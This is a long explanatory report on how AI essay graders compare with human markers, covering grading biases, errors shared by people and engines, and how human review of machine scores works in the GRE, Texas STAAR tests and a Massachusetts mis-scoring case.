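A grammar checker found at least one such error in every essay that had received the top human mark. Mathew and colleagues suspect that people forgive small errors when the argument is strong, but they say existing essay collections can't be used to test this.

Some of this pattern could be a statistical illusion. Essays that get the highest marks from one human have often been lucky, and those that get the lowest have often been unlucky, so a second marker will tend to mark both closer to the middle. Even a perfect grader would therefore appear to squeeze marks towards the middle if we sorted essays by one human's marks and compared the grader with those same marks.

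Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, avoided this problem by sorting American school essays by one human's marks, then comparing the language models' marks with a second human's. All 11 models still showed the squeeze on two of the four essay tasks. It was absent on the third, and on the fourth, which asked for long narratives, the models typically spread the essays further apart than the human did. Mathew and colleagues had taken most of their essays from the two tasks where the squeeze appeared. This supports their findings on those tasks, but also suggests that different tasks might have led to a different conclusion.

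The evidence that language models mark grammar harshly is stronger, at least for essays by learners of English. Kucia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B, the best of their five models, mark 6,482 such essays on six qualities, each from 1 to 5. It marked grammar 1.04 points lower than the human markers did, and conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) 1.05 points lower. It marked cohesion, or how well the parts of an essay connect, only 0.12 points lower. The prompt didn't mention that the writers were still learning English, and Kucia and colleagues think this may have led the models to judge them by a native speaker's standard.

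In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested whether instructions can stop AI graders from penalizing surface features. They wrote good answers to 20 essay questions, then rewrote each answer in three ways meant to preserve its content. Two models marked all the versions out of 10, under instructions not to penalize grammar, spelling, writing style or informal language.

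| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama 3.3 70B | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same changes made little difference to marks for mathematics and programming, where the models could check whether the answer was right. The marking criteria told the models not to deduct marks for slang, so any marks they deducted for it were errors. Many English teachers would deduct those marks, and their own criteria might tell them to. It is also hard to turn an argument into slang without making it less precise, so part of the loss could reflect a real change in content. The experiment is small, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

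The evidence is mixed on whether AI graders reward length more than human graders do. On the American school essays that Kucia and colleagues used, human marks correlated with length at 0.71 and Llama's at 0.47. The lower correlation doesn't show that the model sticks more closely to the criteria, as they suggest, because noisy marks correlate less with everything. On the essays by English learners, the model's marks correlated more strongly with length than the human marks did (0.33 against 0.18).

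Other studies of length also disagree. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which large language models favored longer responses, but in 11 of their own 12 setups, small models became harsher relative to human markers as essays got longer. In *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, GPT-4 showed no bias towards long answers when it ranked students' answers by quality.

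### Three top marks where humans gave 732

In another ETS study, a language model marked essays more harshly than humans did. Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang had GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, mark 13,121 argumentative essays by students in grades 8 to 12, according to The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet. GPT-4o used the same six-point scale and scoring guide as the human markers, but its average mark was 2.8, compared with their 3.7. It gave only three essays the top mark, compared with 732 from the human markers.

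GPT-4o hardly used the top of the scale, and the statistical illusion described above can't explain why. A second human marker might well have disagreed about *which* essays deserved a 6, but would presumably have awarded a similar number of them. Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o no marked examples to show what a 6 looks like, and a few might have helped.

The gap between human and GPT-4o scores was largest for Asian American students. Human markers gave them an average of 4.3 and GPT-4o gave them 3.2, a difference of 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. Neither the human markers nor GPT-4o was given the students' ethnicity, and the researchers don't know why the gap was larger for Asian American students.

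One possible explanation is that Asian American students had the highest human marks, so a grader that avoids high marks would lower theirs the most. Human graders scored these students 0.6 above the overall average. If GPT-4o shrank all such gaps by a third, these students would score 0.4 above its average of 2.8, which matches the 3.2 it gave them.

But this explanation also predicts that groups with low human marks would lose less than average. Black and Hispanic students had the lowest human marks in a sample of 100 essays that the journalist Todd Feathers took from the same collection for *Popular AI essay graders often disagree with humans, and each other*. Yet in the ETS study they lost about as much as white students did. Shrinking gaps may therefore be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

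Some newer models don't share GPT-4o's overall harshness. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested models on 899 English Language answers from mock GCSEs, each marked separately by two examiners. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were closest to neutral on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B were the harshest. GPT-5.5 agreed with the examiners at a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.65 between the examiners.

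Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, which set the mock exams, and the English answers came from only eight questions. They also don't report how many top marks each model gave. A model could be neutral on average and still mark the best essays too low if it marked weak ones too high enough to balance this out.

### When the direction of the error changes

In Sunkavalli's study, harshness varied widely between models. He had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays for ENEM, the country's university entrance exam, which uses a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest averaged 189 points below. All the models' marks correlated with the human marks to a similar degree, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school that chose a model by its correlation could have ended up with either the most lenient or the harshest.

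This can decide whether a student passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays would have passed on the human marks but failed on the marks from Amazon's Nova Lite.

The table shows how far six of the models were from the human marks on these essays and on the American school essays, as a percentage of the scale.

| Model | Brazilian essays | American essays |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3% | −19% |
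| Nova Lite | −15% | −22% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2% | −12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −6% | −22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −19% | −18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −14% | −31% |

Llama was slightly lenient on one set of essays and harsh on the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest model on the American essays but one of the most neutral in the GCSE test. The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 made marks much harsher in Brazil and, if anything, slightly more lenient in the United States. Differences between the human markers could explain some of these contrasts. The order of the models on the American essays also changed considerably when Sunkavalli reworded the marking criteria. But a school could face the same changes whenever it switched exams or rewrote its own criteria.

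AI graders can also be too generous. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System for Handwritten University Exams* (2026), Claude Code gave on average 0.68 marks more than the human grader, despite having three files of detailed marking criteria. The paper concludes that the direction of the bias is not "a fixed property of LLMs" and seems to depend on the model, the criteria, the type of assessment and the language.

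Commercial writing tools marketed to teachers disagree in the same way. Feathers put his 100 essays through two of them, Grammarly and Writable. Human markers had given two of the essays 2 out of 6, but the tools ranked those two in opposite order. Grammarly scored the first 25 out of 100 and the second 73, while Writable gave the first 12.06 out of 18 and the second 6.96.

A second reader's experience with one AI grader can therefore mislead her about the next. Suppose years of reviewing marks from an engine like e-rater have taught her to suspect high marks for long, fluent essays. Her school then replaces the engine with a language model that marks such essays too low. If a long essay deserves 8 and the model gives it 7, her old habit would lead her to take off another mark when she should add one. Harsh models are also a concern because teachers in the Greek experiment corrected the harsh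 mark less when they thought it came from AI.

A company can update the model behind a grading product without changing the product's name, so a teacher may not know that the grader has changed. The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the Brazilian marks by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. A teacher who saw only the new marks might have thought that her students had become worse at writing. Comparing the two versions' marks on the same essays would have shown her that the grader had changed. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five model changes, though the smallest change needed about 100.

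## Shared error: when a blind reader makes the engine's mistake

A teacher who never sees the engine's mark can still give the same wrong mark for the same reason. If she and the engine both treat length and fluency as signs of a good argument, both will give a high mark to a fluent but empty 900-word essay. Hiding the engine's mark prevents anchoring but not this shared error, which comes from what each marker learned before marking the essay.

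### Three routes to the same mistake

The most direct source of shared error is the human marks that a scoring engine learns from. Individual markers' slips roughly cancel over thousands of essays, but a habit that most markers share does not. If markers tend to add a mark for every extra 200 words, regardless of content, the weights that best reproduce their marks will include that bonus. Training therefore removes many of the individual mistakes that a second reader would probably have caught, but keeps the common ones that she is likely to repeat.

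An engine's builders can make shared error worse. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) notes that builders must decide whether to include features such as length, which may be irrelevant to what the exam assesses but bring the engine's marks closer to human ones. Builders whose customers judge them on agreement with human marks have a reason to include such features. Williamson lists bias learned from human marking as a risk for every type of AI grader trained on marked responses, but not for a general language model that is only given a prompt. Such a model may have other biases from the text it was trained on.

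Sample answers can also lead readers and the engine to make the same mistakes. Exam boards train readers on essays with agreed marks so that everyone applies the same standard. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) had 46 experienced readers mark up to 630 essays each and found that the first day's training still influenced them through at least three days of scoring. If the engine learns from the same samples, it and the readers will share any gaps in them.

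Samples can influence a language model too. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) found that ChatGPT's marks correlated better with human marks when its prompt included two marked essays. In later work from the same group, Mathew and colleagues found that such gains were modest and varied between models and essay collections.

Even without shared samples, both markers may work quickly from the same criteria. In the GCSE test by Fox and colleagues, the models received the mark scheme, the question and the answer, and returned a single number at their lowest reasoning setting. One 40-mark writing task gave 24 marks for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy. As Fox and colleagues summarize them, neither heading covers whether the story is the student's own. A student who had memorized a well-chosen story could therefore get a high mark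 from the model and from an examiner who didn't recognize it.

### How human markers respond to surface features

An experiment in Cambridge tested whether examiners' judgements change when a script's features change but its mark doesn't. The researchers took 40 scripts from a 60-mark GCSE chemistry paper and made a second version of each, with the same or nearly the same total. Colleagues copied out both versions of a script in the same handwriting. The six examiners on the panel that set the paper's grade boundaries then ranked the scripts by overall quality, in packs of four. They saw no marks and didn't know that each script had two versions.

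| Change to the script | Average effect on judged quality, in marks |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers instead of blanks | +2.1 |
| More of the marks earned on "good chemistry" questions | +1.6 |
| More of the marks earned on hard questions, fewer on easy ones | +1.4 |
| Better spelling, grammar and punctuation | +1.1 |

The effect of better English was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 2.4 marks. The researchers had expected chemistry examiners to ignore the quality of the English. The largest effect came from filling blanks with wrong answers, even though the mark scheme gave no marks for them. Asking the examiners wouldn't have revealed this, because two thought blanks made a worse impression and another two suggested the opposite.

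These effects are small, and the examiners' rankings still correlated with the original marks at 0.95. The examiners also ranked whole scripts by impression and were told not to re-mark them. An examiner who marked question by question would give zero for both a blank and a wrong answer. Essay marking leaves more room for impressions, because there is usually no list of right answers to check against.

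Kundu and Barbosa measured how closely marks follow surface features on two sets of American school essays. Length correlated with the two human markers' scores at 0.74 and 0.75 on the argumentative essays, and at 0.62 and 0.63 on the narrative essays. They write in their abstract that no feature correlated strongly with human or language-model marks, which is true of readability and of spelling and grammar errors but not of length.

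The two human markers' scores on the argumentative essays correlated at 0.72. Length therefore predicted one marker's scores about as well as the other marker did. From these three correlations, we can estimate that the markers' scores would correlate at only about 0.37 on essays of the same length. The same calculation gives about 0.54 for the narrative essays.

This doesn't show that length misled anyone. Kundu and Barbosa think better writers get more done in the time allowed, which would make length a by-product of quality. But Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, found that length affected highly trained raters' marks beyond what language proficiency explained. If any of the credit for length is undeserved, a second blind reader will tend to give it too.

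Spelling seems to matter much less. In Kundu and Barbosa's data, human marks rose slightly with the number of spelling errors (correlations of 0.10 to 0.21). They suggest that markers overlook errors, but they counted errors per essay, and longer essays have room for more. A person also scored the argumentative essays separately for "conventions" (spelling, grammar, punctuation and capitalization). Those scores correlated with length at 0.63 and with the number of spelling errors at no stronger than −0.09, so even a score for correct English apparently followed how much the student had written.

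Handwriting also influences some examiners. No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments, quotes examiners from a 2018 Ofqual study of GCSE English marking. One dismissed a script with "Scruffy writing, can't be bothered writing too much". Another said that two and a half sides of readable handwriting, set out in paragraphs, would look like a typical 5 out of 8 to a marker who read none of the words.

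Faster marking may make readers rely more on what they can see at a glance, but this is a guess. No More Marking reports that judges take 27 to 34 seconds to decide which of two pieces of writing is better. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, they could read 110 to 135 words across both pieces in that time. Yet the company finds that two people usually make the same choice. Either the difference in quality is often obvious within seconds, or both people rely on something else that they can see that quickly.

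### Language models often make different mistakes

AI graders and human markers often give marks that aren't close, as they would be if the two shared most of their errors. Mathew and colleagues found a kappa of at most 0.34 between language models and human markers, compared with 0.72 between two humans. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a test of ChatGPT on 50 bioscience essays in which one AI mark differed from the human mark by 40 points out of 100. A blind second read would record a gap like that.

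The models also responded to different features. In Kundu and Barbosa's study, ChatGPT's marks had almost no relationship with length (0.00 to 0.20) and fell slightly as spelling errors increased. A human marker who is generous to long essays and a model that is strict about small errors will disagree about a long essay with small errors, which gives someone a reason to look again. For this kind of mistake, a blind reader is probably a better check on a prompted language model than on an engine trained to predict marks like hers.

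That advantage may not last. Kundu and Barbosa's ChatGPT was GPT-3.5, and the Llama 2 model they also tested already followed length more closely (0.45 to 0.66). The University of Cambridge's *AI in University Assessment*, which reports on the 761 psychology assignments that Corsi and colleagues studied, found that AI marks were too sensitive to length and range of vocabulary. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to ThePrint, an Indian news outlet. The university says human markers instead prioritize academic reasoning. Markers would notice a model overrating a long, wordy essay if they do prioritize reasoning, but not if they reward length themselves.

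Low agreement doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Two markers can disagree about most essays because each is inconsistent, yet both overrate the same kind of essay. A school would have to check that kind of essay separately to detect the shared error.

### What a careful reader should catch

A reader who follows the meaning should catch nonsense immediately, as human experts did with the 76 live responses that ETS's BABEL detector flagged. She has the question and any source text in front of her, so she should also notice an essay on the wrong topic or passages copied from the source. Text that the student memorized from elsewhere is harder to catch, because she has to recognize it or notice that it doesn't quite fit.

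Both markers are more likely to overrate an essay for its length, polish and familiar structure, because these usually do accompany good work. In Kundu and Barbosa's data, human marks rose with the number of linking words such as "but" and "however" (correlations of 0.31 to 0.50), though longer essays contain more of them. An essay with "however" and "therefore" in the expected places looks like an argument even when its conclusion doesn't follow, and a tired reader with 200 essays left may not check the reasoning closely enough to notice.

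The effect on students depends on how often the two markers wrongly pass the same essays. Suppose the engine and a blind reader each wrongly pass 20% of the essays that deserve to fail. If their errors are independent, both will pass such an essay 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where 0.16 is 0.2 × 0.8, the variance of an error that occurs 20% of the time.

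| Correlation between misses | Bad essays that both pass | Bad essays that only one passes | Share of the engine's misses that the reader catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| 0 | 40 | 320 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 240 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 160 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 168 | 64 | 16% |

If the two markers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, three times as many bad essays get past both markers as when the misses are unrelated, although neither marker is less accurate. Disagreements halve, from 320 to 160, so a school that treats disagreement as a warning sign would think its marking had improved.

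A mix of easy and hard essays is enough to produce such a correlation, as in Strigini and colleagues' breast-screening arithmetic. If two markers read 1,000 bad essays, they might both catch all 600 that are nonsense or off-topic, while each independently passes half of the 400 that are long and polished. Each marker then misses 20% overall, so they would both pass 40 of the same essays if their errors were independent across the full set. They actually both pass 100, a correlation of about 0.38.

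If the engine's 200 misses are all nonsense essays and the reader's 200 are all polished ones, no bad essay gets past both, as in the first row of the table. A school may therefore gain more from a second reader whose weaknesses differ from the engine's than from one who makes slightly fewer mistakes overall.

### When human marks are the standard

Developers usually test an engine by comparing its marks with human marks, so a mistake that both make counts as a success. If human markers overrate long essays and a new engine doesn't, its better marks will reduce its agreement with them, and its developers may adjust it until it makes the same mistake.

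Williamson writes that engines are trained to match human marks, evaluated against them, or both. The case for an engine's marks is therefore often only as strong as the case for the human marks. She draws on earlier testing research that separates four possible claims: that an engine predicts human marks, complements them, replicates them along with their flaws, or improves on them. By itself, agreement with human marks supports only the first claim.

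New Zealand has used human marks to judge whether an engine is fair. In its response to a review by the educational research council, NZCER (2026), the New Zealand Qualifications Authority was pleased that its engine did about equally well for students of different genders, ethnic groups and social backgrounds. It described this as "consistent with patterns observed in human marking". That is reassuring if the human patterns are fair, but an engine that shared human markers' bias against one group's writing would also be consistent with them.

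The GCSE test shows how little we can conclude from agreement figures. Kappa was 0.75 between GPT-5.5 and the English examiners, and 0.65 between the examiners. If we treat kappa as a correlation and assume unrelated errors, as in Uto's calculation, GPT-5.5's marks would have a reliability of about 0.87 (0.75² ÷ 0.65), compared with 0.65 for a single examiner's, which would make it a much better marker than either examiner.

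But suppose that three-tenths of what the examiners' marks have in common is an undeserved reward for polish, and that GPT-5.5 rewards polish equally. Both agreement figures could be unchanged, but the 0.87 would then measure how consistently the model reproduces a mixture of quality and polish. We would need evidence from outside the marks to tell the two cases apart, such as essays altered to be more polished but no better argued.

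### No More Marking's human and AI judges

No More Marking has some of the largest comparisons of human and AI judgement. Its judges look at two pieces of writing and choose the better one, a method called comparative judgement. A statistical model then combines thousands of choices into a scale that runs from about 300 to 700. The company recommends that AI make 90% of the choices and teachers 10%, so teachers see every piece twice.

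No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports on about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 British secondary schools. The AI agreed with 83% of the teachers' 133,983 decisions. Half of the 22,913 disagreements were by 15 points or less on the scale, and only 324 were by more than 80. Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, put agreement between two humans at about 85%. They infer that the AI broadly values the same things in children's writing as people do.

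No More Marking explained to a reader that the 83% is how often teachers chose the piece that ended up higher on a scale combining all the human and AI choices, rather than how often one AI choice matched one teacher's choice. Because each teacher's choice is a small part of that scale, the comparison slightly favors agreement.

A combined scale should also be less noisy than a single judge. If teachers chose correctly 92% of the time and their errors were unrelated, two teachers would agree on about 85% of pairs (0.92² + 0.08²), but each would agree with a perfect scale on 92%. So if the 85% is agreement between two individual teachers, the AI trails human performance by more than the apparent two points.

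No More Marking also reviewed the largest disagreements and asked schools to do the same. Its *Can you find the AI howler?* reports that every one was a human mistake. After nearly 200,000 pieces of writing, the company still attributed all the really big disagreements to human error, though it thought the AI was wrong in a few smaller ones. Christodoulou says most of the big ones came from teachers pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. One teacher looked again and agreed that poor handwriting had influenced her too much.

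This is good evidence that AI can catch some human mistakes. The AI judges read a typed transcript, so messy handwriting can't influence them as it might a teacher. Comparison with humans has also exposed AI errors. An earlier No More Marking system, which asked a language model for a mark directly, made some baffling decisions, including one where every human who reviewed it sided with the teachers.

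But the reviews happen only when the teachers and the AI disagree. If both prefer a long, polished, empty piece to a short, thoughtful one, the system records an agreement and nobody reviews it. To find such errors, the company would have to review a sample of agreements, or include pairs in which it had deliberately made the longer piece worse. Christodoulou says she has tried to think of ways to get an undeserved top mark from the AI and can't find one that would work. The work that she and Wheadon say remains includes deliberate attacks on the system and comparisons with reading and mathematics tests.

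Christodoulou and Wheadon also point out that the AI's scores rise with age along the curve expected from earlier research on children's writing. An AI that chose at random wouldn't produce that curve, but one that relied heavily on length might, because children also write more as they get older.

Later results could provide an outside standard, but only if they don't depend on the same preferences. In No More Marking's *More GPT marking data*, which used the earlier direct-marking approach, human judgements of children's Year 5 writing correlated at 0.73 with the children's writing scores 18 months later, compared with 0.54 for GPT's marks. Human judges also produced the later scores. If judges in both years rewarded length, and the same children wrote at length both times, this shared preference would raise the human correlation.

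In the summer of 2026, No More Marking piloted a different arrangement with 14 secondary schools. Teachers marked a sample of mock GCSE answers without seeing the AI's marks, and the company then adjusted the AI's marks to bring them closer to the teachers'. This can correct an AI that is harsher or more generous than teachers. But if the teachers give too much credit for polish, the company will be adjusting the AI's marks to an overgenerous standard.

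## Oversight: which scores a human reads and can change

A second reader who is independent of the AI grader and doesn't make its mistakes may still be unable to correct a wrong mark. She may never receive the essay, or the rules may not let her change the mark. For a student, oversight means that somebody can find a wrong mark and correct it, which requires four conditions.

1. The wrong mark reaches a person.
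2. That person can recognize that it is wrong.
3. She has the authority to change it.
4. She has enough time to judge the work properly, and a reason to do so.

A teacher who reviews every AI mark on her own class's essays sees all the wrong marks and can change any of them, but anchoring makes them harder to recognize. If her school keeps the AI's mark unless hers differs by more than 2, she can't correct smaller errors. If she has to justify each override in writing, she has a reason to leave the AI's mark in place. A blind reader can't recognize the AI's error herself because she hasn't seen its mark, so somebody has to compare the two marks afterwards.

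People can also oversee the grading system as a whole, but a testing programme that does this well may still be poor at overseeing individual students' marks. Suppose an exam board has people mark 1,000 essays out of 100,000 and finds that its engine is half a mark too harsh on average. It can then adjust all 100,000 marks. But this doesn't help a student whose unusual essay the engine scored wrongly, unless her essay was among the 1,000.

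### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply to exam marking from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027, so a school would need to check which date is in force.

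The two articles deal mainly with recognition and authority. They don't specify what share of marks people must read or require proof that the overseers catch errors. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since the students in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions despite a warning.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a human sign-off makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who approved its output. Instead, before an agency adopts an algorithm or a form of human oversight, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the oversight works.

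For an AI grader, evidence of whether reviewers catch errors could come from planting wrong marks among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers correct. Green's criticism applies most strongly to sighted review and less to blind marking, which at least leaves a record of disagreements.

### The GRE: a machine that checks a person

For years ETS used e-rater, its automated scoring engine, on GRE essays only for what it calls check scoring. A trained reader marked the essay first, and then e-rater marked it. If the two marks were close, the human mark stood. If they were too far apart, a second person read the essay, and the student got the average of the two human marks.

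Under this design, a person reads every essay, and the machine's score is never counted in the student's score. It can still influence the student's score because it determines which essays get a second reading. Suppose an essay has a true score of 4, human readers are equally likely to give it 3, 4 or 5, and a gap of more than 1 between the human and machine scores triggers a second reading. An accurate engine gives the essay 4 and never triggers a second reading, so the average result is 4.

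Now suppose the engine is biased and gives this kind of essay 5. A first reader who gave it 3 is 2 marks away, so a second person reads it and the average result rises to 3.5. A first reader who gave it 5 matches the engine, so no second person reads it. The average result over all three cases is about 4.17. The engine's bias of one mark biases the scores by a sixth of a mark, because low human marks are corrected by a second reading and high ones are not.

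Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for replacing check scoring with a method that counts the machine's mark. ETS's guidance for test-takers now describes such a method. If the human and e-rater marks closely agree, the final mark is their average. If they don't, a second person reads the essay and the final mark is the average of the two human marks, as before.

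In the example, the biased engine would now produce an average result of about 4.33, with twice the bias it caused under check scoring. But averaging cancels some of each marker's error, so the newer rule may well give most students a more accurate mark. It also gives the engine more influence over the marks of students it consistently scores wrongly. A person still reads every essay under both rules.

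### Texas: a machine that marks first

Texas marks far more work and has people read much less of it. Its State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) include short written answers and essays. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency's technical report on the reading and language arts tests, gives the most detailed account of how the state marks them. A company called Cambium Assessment supplies the scoring engine.

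1. The engine marks every response, using what it learned from human marks on the same questions in earlier trials.
2. Fixed rules give an automatic zero to some responses, including blanks, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of eight words or fewer, and essays that mostly copy the reading passage. These don't go to a person.
3. About 10% of the remaining responses, chosen at random, go to human scorers.
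4. Responses with unusual vocabulary or unusual engine marks go to expert scorers. Responses on which the engine has low confidence, meaning that a statistical model predicts its mark may not match a human's, go to ordinary scorers.
5. The human scorers mark without seeing the engine's mark, and theirs becomes the score of record.
6. A few days after testing ends, Cambium refits the engine on human marks from the random sample. The new version marks everything again, and any responses that it newly flags also go to people.

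Short answers have one human marker, and a second person marks a quarter of them as a check. Two people mark each essay that reaches them. Each marker gives up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for conventions, such as spelling and punctuation, and the student gets the sum of the two markers' points, out of 10. If the markers differ by more than a point on either part, an expert decides.

A human scorer in Texas therefore has procedural independence and complete authority. Her mark replaces the engine's however small the difference, which is more power than the teacher with a two-mark tolerance has. The weak point is how few of the marks reach her. In spring 2024 students wrote 9,690,388 responses, and 71.8% of the final marks came from the engine alone. (The introduction to the agency's report gives 72.2%, but its own counts come to 71.8%.)

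The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the system a little more generously than this. It compares the human scores to those of "a second reader in human scoring models", which is fair for the responses that people read, but nearly three-quarters have no second reader. It also tells schools that responses with condition codes, the labels for blank, copied or otherwise unusual work, go to human scorers. By spring 2024, six of the nine codes led to an automatic zero without anyone reading the response.

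### How well the engine and the humans agreed

The human scorers in Texas mark blind, so anchoring does not complicate the agreement rate as it does the Michigan teaching assistants' acceptance rate. The table compares the random sample with the low-confidence responses. The essay figures are averages over eight grades. The engine has two values because it combines two models, each compared with one human reader.

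| | Random sample: two humans | Random sample: engine and human | Low confidence: two humans | Low confidence: engine and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, exact agreement | 84.8% | 87.1% | 78.9% | 72.5% |
| Short answers, kappa | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Essays, ideas, kappa | 0.77 | 0.80 and 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.52 and 0.54 |
| Essays, conventions, kappa | 0.71 | 0.71 and 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.37 and 0.43 |

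On ordinary responses, the engine's scores agreed with human scores slightly better than human scores agreed with each other. The comparison favors the engine a little because Cambium had refitted it using human scores for about a quarter of the short answers in this sample and about 15% of the essays. The Texas Education Agency notes that the refitting data came mostly from responses on which two human scorers had agreed. The engine therefore learned the clear cases well and had fewer difficult ones to learn from.

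The low-confidence figures support the state's decision to send those short answers to people, since the engine scores them clearly less well than a second human would. On low-confidence essays, though, human readers also agree less with each other. Kappa between two readers falls from 0.77 to 0.53 for ideas and from 0.71 to 0.41 for conventions. Some of that fall reflects the narrower spread of marks on these essays, but exact agreement also fell by about 12 percentage points. These essays are hard for people as well as the engine, so a student whose essay goes to human readers gets their judgement but not necessarily a dependable mark.

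It isn't clear that the human mark improves on the engine's for a short answer in the random sample. Texas discards the engine's mark and usually keeps one person's, although the engine's marks match human marks at least as closely as a second person's do. Ofqual's re-marking experiment found that discarding one of two reasonable marks reduces accuracy. Texas accepts this loss of accuracy for students whose answers are sampled so that people have the final decision.

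### Which wrong marks reach a person

The low-confidence flag is meant to send the engine's likely errors to people. About 19% of eligible short answers had low confidence. The engine and the human scorer disagreed on 27.5% of these, about twice the 12.9% rate in the random sample. These figures imply that roughly 40% of all disagreements were on flagged answers (0.19 × 27.5 ÷ 12.9). The other 60% were on answers the engine scored with adequate confidence, which a person reads only if they fall in the random sample of one in ten.

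The estimate for essays is similar. In the random sample, the engine's mark for ideas was at least 2 points out of 6 away from the human mark on about 10% of essays. Again, about 40% of these gaps were probably on flagged essays. Outside the flagged essays and the random sample, something like 150,000 essays would have kept an engine mark for ideas at least 2 points away from the mark human readers would have given.

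Not all of those 150,000 marks are wrong, since human readers also make errors and a different pair might have agreed with the engine. But nobody could have known which were wrong, because there were no human marks to compare them with.

The automatic zeros get even less human review. In spring 2024, about 10% of essays, or more than 300,000, received one. In third grade, the share was nearly 16%. Most of these zeros are probably right, because an eight-word essay can hardly develop an idea. But the rule against copying gives a zero to any essay if 80% of it exactly matches the passage, the question or the directions, so a student who quotes at length and adds a few good sentences of her own could get no credit for them.

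The random sample wouldn't show whether that happens. It contained 10% of the essays left after the automatic zeros were removed, or 9.0% of all essays. A badly chosen threshold in one of these rules could therefore affect thousands of students without causing any disagreement between the engine and a blind human scorer.

The refitted engine's unusual-vocabulary flag marks responses that contain too many words new to it. Experts read more than 60,000 of these responses and gave zero to between 97% and 100% of them, depending on the question. The Texas Education Agency is considering whether to stop sending such responses to people. That would free experts for work where their judgement changes more marks, but it would also remove a way to notice if future students used unfamiliar words for good reasons. It would be safer to keep reading a small sample.

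### What a 10% sample can detect

Under random sampling, a human is much more likely to see a fault that affects many essays than an error in one student's score. If a fault affects n essays and each has a 10% chance of being sampled, the chance that a human reads at least one of them is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Essays affected by the fault | Chance that at least one is in the sample | Expected number in the sample |
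|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 65% | 1 |
| 22 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 44 | 99% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 10 |

If a fault affects only one student's essay, there is a 90% chance that no human scorer will read it. If it affects 100 essays, a human scorer will almost certainly read at least one of them, but may not notice the fault. Scorers give the sampled essays the right marks without knowing that the engine got them wrong. The other 90 or so students get the right marks only if someone notices that the disagreements between the human and engine scores have a common cause.

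People and engines disagree so often that ten more large disagreements wouldn't stand out. In the third-grade random sample of 29,625 essays, the human and engine scores for ideas already differed by 2 or more points on about 7%, or more than 2,000 essays.

The state's monitoring rules would miss much larger faults. They flag a question if the engine's average mark differs from the human average by more than 0.15 of a standard deviation, which is about 0.24 of a point for third-grade ideas. If a fault took 3 points off some essays and the engine otherwise matched the human average, the fault would have to affect about 8% of essays, from some 23,000 children, before the difference reached that limit. Kappa would fall from 0.87 to just above the state's minimum of 0.70.

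The sample could reveal a much smaller fault than that. With nearly 30,000 essays, random variation in the average gap is only about 0.005 of a point. A shift of 0.015 would be suspicious, and the same fault would cause that shift if it affected 0.5% of essays, or about 1,500. The limits are meant for judging whether an engine is good enough to use, and they are reasonable for that. To find a fault, an analyst would need to compare each day's average gap with those of previous days and look separately at groups of similar essays. The agency reviews reports on the engine daily during testing, so it has the data to do this.

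A fault of about that size occurred in Massachusetts in 2025. NBC10 Boston reported that the state's testing contractor, Cognia, found about 1,400 essays that AI had scored wrongly, and that people gave a second reading to 10% of the AI-scored essays. If the errors were spread at random over those essays, about 140 should have been in the sample, and the chance that it contained none is effectively zero. Yet in the case that NBC10 Boston traced, a third-grade teacher in Lowell reported the problem after reading her students' essays over the summer and seeing that some of the marks didn't fit.

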